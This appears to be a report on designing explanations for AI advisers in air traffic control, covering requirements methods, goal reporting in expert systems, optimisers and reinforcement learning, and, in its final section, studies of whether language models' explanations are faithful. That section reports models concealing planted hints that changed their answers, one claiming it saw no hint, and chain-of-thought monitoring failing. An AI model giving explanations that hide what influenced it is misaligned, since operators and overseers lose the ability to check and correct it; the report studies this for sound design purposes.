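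CREST derives five guidelines from its framework. Explanations should include relevant causes, include relevant features, suit their audience, involve the person receiving them, and help that person act where necessary. These are sensible design principles, but the framework is based mainly on theory and earlier research and only secondarily on the workshops, so the guidelines are not a count of what analysts asked for.

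Managers have different concerns again. CREST's *AI and Senior Managers* (2021), a guide from the same project, covers how to ensure analysts' expertise is used appropriately alongside AI. CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), based on seven months' research across UK government, examines how intelligence produced partly by AI should be communicated to senior decision-makers. Both concern people who may never see the analyst's screen, so interviewing only analysts would be a poor way to learn what those people need.

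### What the German review found

Theis and colleagues' DLR review shows how much a team can learn before it interviews anyone. They searched scientific databases, Google Scholar and the NASA and DLR collections between August and October 2022. The method section describes 521 records, of which they assessed 109 in detail and reviewed 48. It doesn't explain the abstract's total of 236 articles. The 48 works date from 1980 to 2022 and cover many fields.

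The researchers asked what information makes AI understandable, what makes people accept it, and which ways of presenting information people trust. They found that end users mainly want to know why a system produced a result. Users often also want to see the underlying data and know how good it is, including whether it is up to date. People understand explanations well when they compare outcomes, such as why one result occurred and not another. Causal information helps in unfamiliar situations, but it can make people with prior experience less confident and less accurate.

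In one study in the review, different groups needed different information about the same autonomous ship. Operators and crew wanted to know its current state, its intentions and when to take over. Passengers wanted confirmation that it could see and avoid other objects.

A design team can use these findings as a checklist for interviews, provided it distinguishes what helps people understand the AI from what makes them accept it. According to the review, people are more likely to accept AI if they know that colleagues or professional experts trust it. Telling people that senior controllers trust the adviser might therefore make them more likely to accept every swap, including the bad ones, without helping them check whether a swap is good.

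Theis and colleagues say their requirements need validation in each field. They had begun a two-day workshop with nine controllers from German and Austrian air traffic services.

### A grid for a runway sequencing adviser

A design team can collect the results of all these methods in a grid of roles and conditions. Each cell contains a question, the time available to answer it, and the level of explanation that answers it. The entries below are examples that a real team would replace with its own findings. The novice is a trainee, and the emergency is a blocked runway.

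| | Routine | High workload | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | "Why is this order better than mine?" 30 seconds; reasoning | "Is the slot time behind this swap current?" 5 seconds; data source | "Does this sequence still apply?" 2 seconds; headline |
| **Supervisor** | "Do swaps go wrong more often after slot changes?" 600 seconds; data source | "Should we keep using the adviser in this rush?" 60 seconds; reasoning | "Which aircraft are missing from the sequence?" 15 seconds; data source |
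| **Novice** | "Why does the order matter here?" 120 seconds; reasoning | "What should I check before accepting?" 10 seconds; headline | "Do I follow this or hand over to my instructor?" 3 seconds; headline |

The grid is most useful where the explanation a user needs takes longer to read than the time she has. The busy operator has five seconds, but the answer she needs is at the data-source level, which can take up to a minute to read in the Alicante assistant's design. The designer therefore has to move the age of the slot time into the headline. The supervisor has a similar problem in an emergency, and permanently displaying the number of aircraft missing from the sequence could solve it.

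Some cells need no explanation from the adviser. For example, a trainee with three seconds should know from training when to hand over. The adviser can remove any doubt by stating in its headline that the sequence is no longer valid.

### From an entry to a requirement

The requirement "Controllers need to know whether the slot time is current" is too vague to test. Winikoff and colleagues' scoresheet can make it more precise. The scoresheet was designed to assess an AI system's explanations and to specify what a new system should provide. The table fills in its main parts for the busy operator's question.

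| Part of the scoresheet | What it records | Entry for the slot-time question |
|---|---|---|
| Veracity | Whether explanations reliably reflect the system's actual reasoning, and what ensures this | High; the display and the optimiser read the same slot record |
| Global explanation | Information on how the system works and how well | Both, given in training |
| Features of each explanation | Whether it is customised or interactive, and whether it indicates confidence and scope | None required in five seconds |
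| Concepts | What it refers to, such as features, goals or actions | A feature: the slot time and its age |
| Question type | Factual, why, why not, contrastive or hypothetical | Factual: when did the adviser last receive this slot time? |
| Automation | Whether the system generates the answer itself | Fully automated |

The scoresheet doesn't include the time available or a pass mark, so the team has to add them. The finished requirement might read: "Whenever a swap depends on a slot time, the headline shows how long ago the adviser received it. In at least 95% of cases during a busy simulated hour, controllers can tell within five seconds whether the slot time was received more than five minutes ago." This requirement is more useful than a promise of clear and timely information because a design can fail it.

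Engineers can test veracity separately. Winikoff and colleagues suggest looking for two scenarios in which the system behaves differently but gives the same reason. In the tower, engineers could run the same traffic twice, changing only the slot time. If the adviser recommends a swap in only one run but its explanation mentions only the taxi time in both, the explanation has left out the cause.

Only the scoresheet's developers have used it so far. They applied it to six systems, from a taxi-scheduling simulation to ChatGPT recommending activities for travellers, and left its use for writing requirements to future work. The ChatGPT example shows why veracity needs its own entry. ChatGPT answered a wide range of questions about its recommendations, so it would have met a requirement that listed only question types, but there was no information on whether its answers reflected the actual reasons.

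### Removing a layer to separate wishes from needs

Meeting the five-second requirement would show that controllers can read the slot's age, but not that reading it improves their decisions. Researchers can test this by hiding the age and checking whether controllers accept more bad advice.

Controllers would handle simulated traffic with an adviser that is usually right. Researchers would plant a few faults, such as an old slot time, a missing aircraft or a wrong taxi estimate. Each controller would work some sessions with the full display and others with one layer removed. The traffic would differ between sessions, and the order of sessions would vary. The researchers would count the bad recommendations each controller rejects and the good ones she accepts.

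Suppose every controller asked for the reasoning layer, but removing it changes neither count. Controllers then want the layer but don't need it for these decisions, though it may still deserve a place because supervisors or trainees use it. Now suppose nobody asked for the slot's age, but removing it cuts the detection of old slot times from 60% to 30%. Controllers need the age even though they didn't ask for it. Detection of missing aircraft should stay about the same, since the slot's age is unrelated to them. If it falls too, displaying the age may have been making controllers more suspicious in general.

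The errors people miss can help researchers find out what explanations they need. In an experiment by Morar and Baber (2017), described by Baber and colleagues, participants managed traffic on a road network. They chose an action, gave a reason and interpreted a graph, then compared their answers with a computer's, which were sometimes wrong. They often failed to notice that the computer had named a different motorway ramp or misread the graph. A designer could make the ramp's name more prominent, although participants might never have asked for that.

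Baber and colleagues also observe that errors are especially hard to handle when the computer is more than 80% reliable, because people then have to examine its advice more closely than if it were usually wrong or always right. A realistic test therefore takes a long time. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and a controller receives 20 an hour, she needs five hours in the simulator to meet five faults. With 16 controllers, that gives 80 faults for each version of the display. If they caught 60% with a layer and 45% without it, the difference would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, even if all 80 results were independent. Researchers can plant more faults to save time, but controllers may then check the advice more carefully than they would at work.

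Hepenstal reports a related comparison in which ten intelligence analysts used Pan in a realistic investigation. The half who had information about how the system worked were better able to reason about the data and form hypotheses. The work on Pan has thus progressed from interviews to design to a test with users. But each group had only five analysts, and better reasoning does not show that they would catch wrong advice.

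### Who takes part

Small samples can miss needs that only some people have. If one controller in ten has a particular need, a random group of eight has a 43% chance of including nobody who has it. With 20 controllers, the chance falls to 12%. Volunteers also aren't a random group. Most of the controllers in Fennedy and colleagues' study were positive about AI, and six of the eight had already used tools such as ChatGPT. Colleagues who dislike AI might reject more advice, or want different evidence before accepting it.

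*An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021) reports interviews with seven defence analysts but leaves one out because that person's role was significantly different. This makes the other six easier to compare. For a tower adviser, however, the unusual role might be the supervisor's, and a team would do better to analyse it separately than to leave it out.

Senior people also tend to speak for junior ones. MHRA's *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report* describes a workshop for the UK medicines regulator, where experts from the health service, government, universities and industry discussed what different stakeholders need from explanations. These experts can advise on policy, but a newly qualified doctor on a night shift might describe her needs differently. All the controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed were licensed, so none could speak as a current trainee.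 One said that past a certain stage, it becomes very difficult to explain things from a beginner's point of view.

Including trainees doesn't fully solve the problem. The controllers recalled that some trainees hesitate to ask questions for fear of looking foolish, so a trainee interviewed in front of her instructor may say that everything is clear. Researchers should talk to trainees alone and also watch them use the adviser, because a trainee who accepts a planted fault has shown that she needs an explanation, even if she might not admit it.

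Emergencies are even harder to study, because perhaps nobody in the tower has experienced the kind in question. Controllers can only guess what they would want to know if the runway were suddenly blocked, and they will probably imagine themselves calmer than they would be. Accident reports and interviews at other airports can provide real cases. A simulator can present an unexpected emergency, but each controller can be surprised by it only once. A tower with 20 controllers would get at most 20 first reactions, or ten per display if it were comparing two.

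## How an AI adviser can report its tactical and strategic goals

When a controller asks why the adviser's order of aircraft is better than hers, she is asking what the new order is meant to achieve. A full answer includes both the tactical goal, such as saving the third aircraft's slot, and the strategic goal behind it, such as keeping the afternoon's departures on schedule.

Good advice can look wrong to someone who knows only the tactical goal. For example, an adviser might recommend leaving the runway empty for two minutes while a departure waits beside it. The tactical goal, to leave a gap, is a poor reason for the wait unless the controller also knows that three arrivals are coming in close together and that the gap lets all of them land.

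Bad advice can also look right when each step is judged alone. An adviser that minimises passengers' total delay might put six airliners, one after another, ahead of a small private aircraft. Each swap saves some passengers time, so a controller who reads only the tactical goals may accept all six. She would object if she knew the strategic goal, because she thinks nobody should wait that long.

Kirwan's requirements cover both tactical and strategic goals, and they may become more necessary. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes assistants that, within about a decade, could form goals and act on them alongside pilots and controllers. How such a system could report its goals depends on how it works, because engineers can read the goals directly from some systems but have to infer them from the behaviour of others.

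### MYCIN and NEOMYCIN

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections. It stored medical knowledge as if-then rules and worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, for example, it searched for rules whose conclusions named one. If a rule required a missing fact, finding that fact became a new goal, and MYCIN asked the doctor when it couldn't work out the fact itself.

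A doctor using MYCIN could respond to any of its questions by typing WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and shows the rule that connects the two. A second WHY moves up to the next goal, identifying the organism. HOW moves down instead. For example, MYCIN replies "You said so" when the doctor asks how it established the result of a stain test.

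These answers were faithful because MYCIN kept a record of the goals it had pursued and the rules it had tried, and translated those same rules into English. But the record didn't contain the strategy behind the rules. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes a rule that first checks whether the patient has meningitis and later whether the meningitis is bacterial. A doctor would recognise this as working from the general to the specific, but MYCIN couldn't explain that strategy because the rule's author had expressed it only in the order of the conditions.

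MYCIN's successor, NEOMYCIN, stored its diagnostic strategy separately from its medical facts. Clancey and Letsinger write in *NEOMYCIN* that they intended the system for a teaching program, since students have to learn how to approach a diagnosis as well as the medical facts. By 1983 it had 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 "metarules" for carrying them out. Neither the tasks nor the metarules mentioned medicine, so the same strategy might have worked in other fields.

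In Hasling and colleagues' example of the kind of explanation they wanted, the program asks whether a patient is taking any medication. It explains that it is trying to determine whether she is taking penicillin, and that it asks general questions before specific ones where possible. The first reason is the tactical goal and the second is the strategy. NEOMYCIN logged each task and what it was about, so it could explain the strategy in general terms or with the details of the case.

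The designers had to build this in from the start. The explanations had gaps where part of the decision-making was in ordinary program code, so the designers rewrote two such functions as tasks. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that making strategic knowledge explicit also makes a system easier to modify.

Trials of NEOMYCIN showed that people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of strategy.

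### What an optimiser can report

An optimiser has an objective, the quantity it minimises or maximises, and constraints, the conditions any acceptable answer must meet. People write both, so a designer can take the strategic goal directly from the objective. To find the tactical goal, the designer has to compare the recommended answer with an alternative.

In an invented case, two aircraft are waiting to depart from one runway. H is heavy and ready at 0 seconds, and L is light and ready at 20 seconds. L must take off at least 180 seconds after H because of the turbulent air that a heavy aircraft leaves behind it, but H has to wait only 90 seconds after L. The objective is the same as in the Alicante sequence assistant, to get the last aircraft away as early as possible. If t(H) and t(L) are the take-off times, the optimiser has to:

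- minimise the later of t(H) and t(L)
- keep t(H) ≥ 0 and t(L) ≥ 20
- keep either t(L) ≥ t(H) + 180 or t(H) ≥ t(L) + 90

| | H first | L first |
|---|---|---|
| H takes off | 0 seconds | 110 seconds |
| L takes off | 180 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Last take-off | 180 seconds | 110 seconds |
| H waits | 0 seconds | 110 seconds |
| L waits | 160 seconds | 0 seconds |

The optimiser recommends L first. This may look wrong to the controller, because H is ready now and the runway will stay empty for 20 seconds. Three short lines would explain it:

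- Tactical goal: "L first. Both away by 110 seconds instead of 180."
- Strategic goal: "Aim: last take-off as early as possible."
- Trade-off: "H waits 110 seconds. With H first, L would wait 160."

The controller needs to be told the trade-off because the objective does not depend on who waits. The optimiser would recommend L first even if H had 300 people on board and L had two. Multiplying each wait by the number of people waiting gives 320 person-seconds with H first and 33,000 with L first. A controller who thinks this difference matters might choose H first, but she could not learn from either goal that there was a choice to make.

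The designer can also calculate when the recommendation holds. If L is ready r seconds after H, the order with L first finishes at r + 90 seconds. The order with H first finishes at 180 seconds, provided L is ready by then. L first is therefore better only if r is less than 90. A line such as "Holds if L is ready within 90 seconds" gives the controller something to check with L's crew.

A true statement of the objective may still fail to explain the recommendation. If a third aircraft can't take off until 400 seconds, the last take-off is at 400 seconds whether H or L goes first. The optimiser could return either order, and the explanation "L first, to finish sooner" would be false. The assistant could truthfully report that both orders meet the aim equally well, so the controller may as well keep her own. Engineers can detect such ties by forcing the other order and solving the problem again.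 Venditti and colleagues do not describe how the Alicante assistant handles them.

The Alicante optimiser considers only the aircraft that the controller currently has to put in order, and its strategic goal is to finish that list early. A display that described this goal as a plan for the afternoon would overstate how far ahead the optimiser plans.

### Goal trees and what people prefer to read

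Some systems store their goals explicitly. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores what it treats as true (beliefs), what it is meant to achieve (desires) and the plans it has adopted (intentions). Its designers often arrange the goals as a tree. In the tower, "keep departures on schedule" might branch into "save slots at risk" and "keep taxiways clear". The swap would come under "save slots at risk" and would apply only if the third aircraft would otherwise miss its slot.

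To explain the swap, the system reads the goals above it. The goal directly above the swap is its tactical goal, and the next one up is its strategic goal. The condition is the belief that triggered the swap.

In *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, Harbers, Broekens and colleagues asked people which of these elements they found most useful. The explanations were about characters in training scenarios, such as firefighters, whose behaviour trainees need to understand.

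| Participants | Scenario | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 8 navy instructors | Fire aboard a ship | A goal in 72% to 83% of choices, depending on the type of action |
| 20 people new to the task | House fire | The belief in 34% to 97% of choices |
| 30 people who knew the task | Making pancakes | The goal directly above the action scored 2.9 to 3.2 out of 5, and the belief 2.4 to 2.8 |

People who knew the task tended to choose goals, while newcomers tended to choose beliefs. Harbers and colleagues suggest that beliefs are harder to work out from the situation, so newcomers learn more from them, and that experts may pay more attention to the bigger picture. The instructors chose the higher-level goal half the time when an action was one of several that all had to be done. When they wrote their own explanations, they never used more than two elements.

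Harbers and colleagues recommend explaining an action by giving the belief and the goal directly above it in the goal hierarchy. For the swap, the explanation would be "Third aircraft would miss its slot; swap to save it". When the action is one of several ways to reach the same goal, they recommend giving the next goal up instead. For example, saying that someone cycles to the shop in order to go to the shop explains nothing, so the system should say that they want to buy ingredients.

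This is a sensible default for the tower, partly because the controller can check the belief. But the studies measured what people liked, and even the best-rated type of explanation averaged only 3.4 out of 5. The choice between beliefs and goals may also matter less than the setting. Abdulrahman and Richards tested belief, goal and combined explanations with a virtual adviser that gave students tips on reducing study stress. Whether students intended to change their behaviour also depended on their circumstances, their relationship with the adviser and the behaviour it recommended.

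How informative a goal tree is depends on how it is designed. Harbers and colleagues show that two trees can produce identical behaviour but different explanations. If a designer had put the swap under "keep taxiways clear", the controller would see a different reason for the same advice. Controllers should therefore review the tree as well as the advice it produces.

### "Why not my plan?"

A controller who already has a plan needs only the reasons that favour the adviser's plan over hers. A contrastive explanation gives these reasons by answering the question "Why this instead of that?" Researchers call the rejected alternative the foil.

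Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, produces contrastive explanations by removing reasons that don't distinguish the agent's choice from the alternative the user asks about. In his example, an office agent picks up its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to the shop's. If someone asks why it took its own card and not a colleague's, only two parts remain: its own card was available, and it prefers to use that one. Across 1,000 randomly generated goal trees, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full one had more than about ten parts.

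Winikoff then tested the explanations with 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone in three situations each. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. People who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who received full ones, but neither group trusted them significantly more than people who received no explanation. In two situations, people given the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none.

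Winikoff regards both systems as trustworthy, so more trust was appropriate here. The experiment doesn't show whether a contrastive explanation would help anyone spot a bad decision.

A contrastive explanation can go wrong by choosing an unhelpful alternative. In one situation in the study, the explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air. Participants may never have considered tossing it, and the comparison left out the more useful fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff advises letting users name the alternative. A controller could do this by dragging the electronic strips into her own order, and the adviser could then show when each aircraft would take off under both plans.

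A user and an AI adviser sometimes disagree because they are working from different facts. Model reconciliation, developed by Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University, addresses this. The planning system keeps a second model of what the user believes about the situation. It then looks for the smallest set of corrections to that model that would make its plan the best one there too.

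In the two-departure case, the controller might think that H must also wait 180 seconds behind L. She would then calculate that L first finishes at 200 seconds, so H first would look better. To correct the comparison, the adviser only has to tell her that H needs 90 seconds behind L. If she also has the wrong parking stand in mind for H, the adviser can leave that error uncorrected because it doesn't affect the order.

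The adviser has to guess what the controller believes unless she tells it, and her belief may be right. If L's crew has just told her by radio that they need another two minutes, L won't be ready until 140 seconds, and the order with L first would finish at 230 seconds. The adviser's data would then be wrong, and she would need a way to correct them. A system designed only to correct her would keep recommending the wrong order.

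### Splitting a learned value into reasons

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Many such systems estimate how much future reward each available action will bring and choose the action with the highest total. The total alone gives no reason for the choice. With reward decomposition, the system learns a separate estimate for each type of reward, and the estimates add up to the total:

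Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Here, s is the situation, a is the action, and each term on the right is the expected future reward of one type. The table gives invented values for an adviser trained to avoid four kinds of penalty.

| Type of reward | Keep the order | Swap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed slots | −60 | −5 | +55 |
| Fuel | −12 | −10 | +2 |
| Waiting time | −25 | −30 | −5 |
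| Late changes for crews | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| **Total** | **−97** | **−65** | **+32** |

The adviser recommends the swap because −65 is better than −97. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues propose shortening such a comparison to a "minimum sufficient explanation". The swap's 55-point advantage on missed slots outweighs its 25 points of drawbacks, even without counting fuel. "Saves slots, despite a late change" would therefore be enough for a headline.

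Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested the method with 124 people who had not studied AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to choose which of four targets to attack. Some saw bars for the six types of reward, some saw maps of the parts of the screen that influenced the agent, some saw both, and some saw neither. After 14 decisions, they described how the agent worked.

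People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. Those who saw the bars also did better overall than those who didn't. But how well people predicted the agent's next move varied greatly between decisions, and they showed no sign of improving with practice.

The agent's estimates often included a heavy penalty for damaging its own side, even for attacks on the enemy. This flaw in its learning was hard to see in its behaviour because it appeared to attack its own side only when it had no other option. Only eight people noticed the flaw, and all of them had seen the reward bars, although most people who saw the bars missed it too.

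Participants had eight minutes for most decisions, far longer than a controller would have. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar 2020 comparison, in which reward decomposition again helped people understand the agent but may have overloaded some of them. In the tower, the full table would suit a supervisor or a training session, while the controller would need only the one or two largest differences.

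Reward decomposition doesn't separate tactical from strategic goals. The −60 for missed slots might refer to the third aircraft or to five others that haven't left their stands. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) addresses this by showing the outcomes expected at different times after an action. *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* describes a related method, which estimates when a reward will arrive and how confident the agent is of getting it. A designer could present the next few minutes as the tactical goal and the rest of the hour as the strategic one.

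The discount factor, a setting that makes later rewards count for less, partly determines how far ahead the agent looks. Anderson and colleagues used 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counted for about 35% of its value and one 20 steps away for about 12%. An adviser trained in this way would give little weight to what happens at the end of the afternoon, and its report shouldn't suggest otherwise.

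### Strategy summaries

Reward decomposition explains one decision at a time, whereas a strategy summary shows how an agent behaves in a few selected situations to give people a sense of its general approach. A common method is to pick moments when the agent's best and worst options differ most in estimated value. During training, a controller might watch ten such moments from the past month and notice that the adviser nearly always protects slots, even when this means a late change for a taxiing crew.

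*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines the two methods. In its user studies, both helped people identify the agents' priorities. Reward decomposition was generally more useful for this, and the summaries added most when the agents' priorities differed only slightly.

A summary takes too long to watch during live traffic, and its examples can mislead. Viewers may learn little from dramatic moments about the routine swaps that make up most of the adviser's work, so a training set should include some of those swaps too.

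### When the reported goal isn't the whole story

An objective is often a measurable proxy for what people want. Controllers want safe, orderly and reasonably fair traffic, but the optimiser minimises the time of the last take-off. The message "Aim: last take-off as early as possible" describes the optimiser's objective accurately, but a controller couldn't learn from it that fairness was never considered. A short list of what the objective leaves out, such as passenger numbers and connecting flights, would help her see when to rely on her own judgment instead. She could learn the list in training, since it rarely changes.

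Advisers also have to balance conflicting goals. Montese notes in *Explaining Agent Intentions* that existing methods often assume an agent has a single goal or several independent ones. In a control tower, saving one flight's slot can mean losing another's. If the adviser reports only the goal it prioritised, the controller can't see the trade-off, which is what they most need to judge.

A learned system may have no plan to report. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) studied an agent that played Pac-Man without knowing the rules. It had learned only which actions brought the most reward. Its moves often matched what a person would have done, so observers could easily read purposes into them, but other moves looked strange.

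The same could happen with a tower adviser that seems to be saving slots. It may only have learned to move aircraft forward when they have been taxiing for a long time, which usually saves the slots too. If engineers rerun the same traffic without the slot and the adviser still recommends the swap, saving the slot isn't the reason.

For such a system, the most honest strategic report is probably a forecast. Engineers could run the adviser through 100 simulations of the next half hour and report that it put the heavy aircraft last in 80. The controller would know what to expect without being told that the adviser had a plan. Over a few weeks, she could check how often the forecasts came true.

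### Announcing a change of goal

The adviser's recommendations can change while its aim stays the same. If L's crew reports a delay and the order switches to H first, the controller needs to be told only the new fact, "L not ready until 140 seconds". A change in the aim is more serious, because everything she has learned to expect from the adviser may be wrong. For example, an emergency arrival might change the aim from "last take-off as early as possible" to "keep the runway clear".

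In that case, the announcement should give the new aim, the old one, the reason for the change, and what happens to any advice she has already accepted. A message such as "Now: keep runway clear for emergency. Was: early take-offs. L and H hold" takes a few seconds to read. If recommendations normally take effect when nobody responds, they should not do so until she has acknowledged the new aim. The current aim should then stay in view, as supporters of continuous displays recommend.

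Frequent small changes in an estimate cause a different problem. If the estimate of when L will be ready keeps moving between 85 and 95 seconds, the best order changes each time it crosses 90. Yet even at 85 seconds, putting L first saves only five seconds. The designer could require a saving of at least 15 seconds before the adviser changes the order, and fix the order once a crew has received its instructions. The stated aim should then include these rules, since the adviser will sometimes keep an order slightly slower than the best one.

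### Letting operators change the priorities

A controller who disagrees with the adviser's aim can reject its recommendations one at a time, but the adviser will keep making similar ones. Letting her change its priorities may be easier. In the two-departure case, the designer could replace the objective with total waiting time and let her choose how much more H's waiting counts than L's. If H departs first, only L waits and the total is 160. If L departs first, the total is 110 times the weight she gives H's waiting. The adviser therefore recommends H first when that weight is above about 1.45. A slider for setting the weight is more useful if it shows her this threshold.

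She can also change the advice without changing the aim. The Alicante assistant lets users adjust the time between flights, which is a constraint. If she increased the gap for H behind L from 90 to 170 seconds, the order with L first would finish at 190 seconds, and the adviser would switch to H first. The explanation should mention her setting, or she may think the traffic caused the change. Designers must also prevent anyone from setting a gap below the safety minimum.

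Priorities set by one person affect others. A supervisor might choose the aim for the shift and let controllers override it for particular aircraft. At a handover, the screen would have to show any override still in force. The log should also record the override with each recommendation, because a supervisor might otherwise later blame the adviser for an order that followed from a controller's choice.

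Some advisers are easier to adjust than others. An optimiser can solve the problem again with new weights in its usual time. A BDI agent can follow a new preference if its designers have given it a suitable alternative plan. A reinforcement-learning system is harder to change, because its reward estimates are based on it continuing to act on the old priorities. Doubling the weight on waiting time in the earlier table would change the totals, but the estimates behind them would still be based on the adviser putting slots first in later decisions. Unless its engineers trained it for a range of priorities, they would have to retrain it before the controller could rely on its advice or its reasons.

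## Whether a language model's account of its goals can be believed

An optimiser can report only the objective and constraints that people wrote for it. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer whatever the controller asks. It can tell her in a few words why the third aircraft should go first, give a trainee who asks the same question a paragraph about departure slots, and give a supervisor a summary of the week's swaps. All three can ask follow-up questions in their own words, so designers don't have to decide in advance how many layers the explanation needs.

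A language model writes its explanation by the same process that writes its advice. It produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece to fit what came before. When the controller asks why it recommended the swap, the recommendation is already part of the text that the answer has to fit. The model may give the reason that led to the recommendation, or the reason a competent controller would most likely offer for it.

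MYCIN could answer a doctor's repeated WHY questions only until they reached its top goal. A language model has no such limit, and if the controller keeps asking, it will generate a strategic goal whether or not one influenced the swap.

### Sounding like a controller

Fluency is poor evidence that an explanation is true, partly because language models learn to sound right more easily than they learn to decide correctly. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models answer the pilot's radio calls from a real light-aircraft flight around San Francisco Bay, then compared their replies with the real controller's over 36 exchanges. The models reliably reproduced the form of controllers' speech but fell short on its operational content. One model replied "Roger" when it should have ended radar service and handed the pilot over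 to Hayward.

An adviser's record of good advice does not show that its explanations are accurate. *RFEval* (2026) found that a model's accuracy did not reliably indicate whether its reasoning determined its answers. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) likewise found no consistent link between faithfulness and correct answers, although less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain. An adviser could therefore give good advice for a year while giving the wrong reasons for it.

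### The hint test

Researchers can't simply compare an explanation with the model's real reasons, because nobody can yet read those reasons directly. They plant a reason instead and see whether the model reports it:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the hint's influence.

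*CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and every hint points to a wrong answer. It also avoids multiple-choice questions, so that the model is less likely to give the hinted answer by chance.

In the tower, the hint could be a line in the adviser's input saying that the supervisor likes a particular airline to leave early.

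*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how Turpin and colleagues established the method in 2023. They either arranged worked examples so that the position of the right answer followed a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. These cues changed the models' answers, but the models' written explanations didn't mention them.

Those models wrote out their steps only when a prompt asked for them. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write at length before answering. Many researchers hoped this text, called the chain of thought, would be more faithful. In 2025, Anthropic tested two such models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, its reasoning mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases. *Can We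 Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a reasoning model used a hint but wrote that it saw none.

### Newer models and the gap between reasoning and answer

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and it was not noticeably higher for larger models than for smaller ones.

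These rates look much better than Anthropic's, but the two studies are hard to compare. Young's hints were more explicit, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% on them, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study. The rates also depend on the scoring method. Young used another language model as the judge, and a second method put the overall rate at 82.6% on the same cases.

The differences between kinds of hint tell a designer more than the average does.

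| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it | A similar influence in a tower |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | The order it recommended two minutes ago |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | The supervisor's known preference |
| The answer appears in data attached to the question | 69.9% | An old plan left in the data feed |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | A target on which the airport scores the adviser |
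| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 79.4% | No obvious equivalent |

The models were least open about the two influences that would affect a tower adviser every day. If the adviser sticks to an order because it recommended that order earlier, the controller needs to know, since the traffic may have changed.

She would also normally read only the final answer, not the chain of thought, which can run to thousands of words. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same gap. The supervisor's log should keep the reasoning as well as the explanation shown on the controller's screen, because the reasoning may mention an influence that the explanation omits.

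*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) acknowledges that its hint test checks for only one artificial cue, while many factors may affect a real answer. A model that mentions the planted hint could still omit every other factor that affected its answer, so the test is better at exposing unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones.

### When a task needs written reasoning

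The optimists' best reply is that most of these questions were too easy. A model that can answer immediately doesn't need its written reasoning, which may only justify a choice already made. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that the reasoning is much more informative when the model can't reach the answer without it. In their experiments, models had great difficulty hiding what they were doing on such tasks.

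In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this argument on difficult problems, including diagnosing thyroid disease from up to 22 facts about a patient. They counted reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis when forced to answer immediately. They then removed one fact, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model reached the diagnosis with and without it.

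The comparison gives a minimum for how often the fact mattered. If p₁ is the share of runs that reach the answer with the fact present, and p₀ the share without it, then:

minimum share of those answers that depended on the fact = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose the tower adviser recommends a swap in 80 of 100 runs when its input names the airline, and in 60 of 100 when it doesn't. At least 20 of the 80 recommendations, or 25%, depended on the airline's name, so faithful reasoning would mention the airline in at least 20 of them. If the reasoning mentions it in only four, then at least 16 of the other 76 explanations left out the airline's influence, although nobody can tell which ones.

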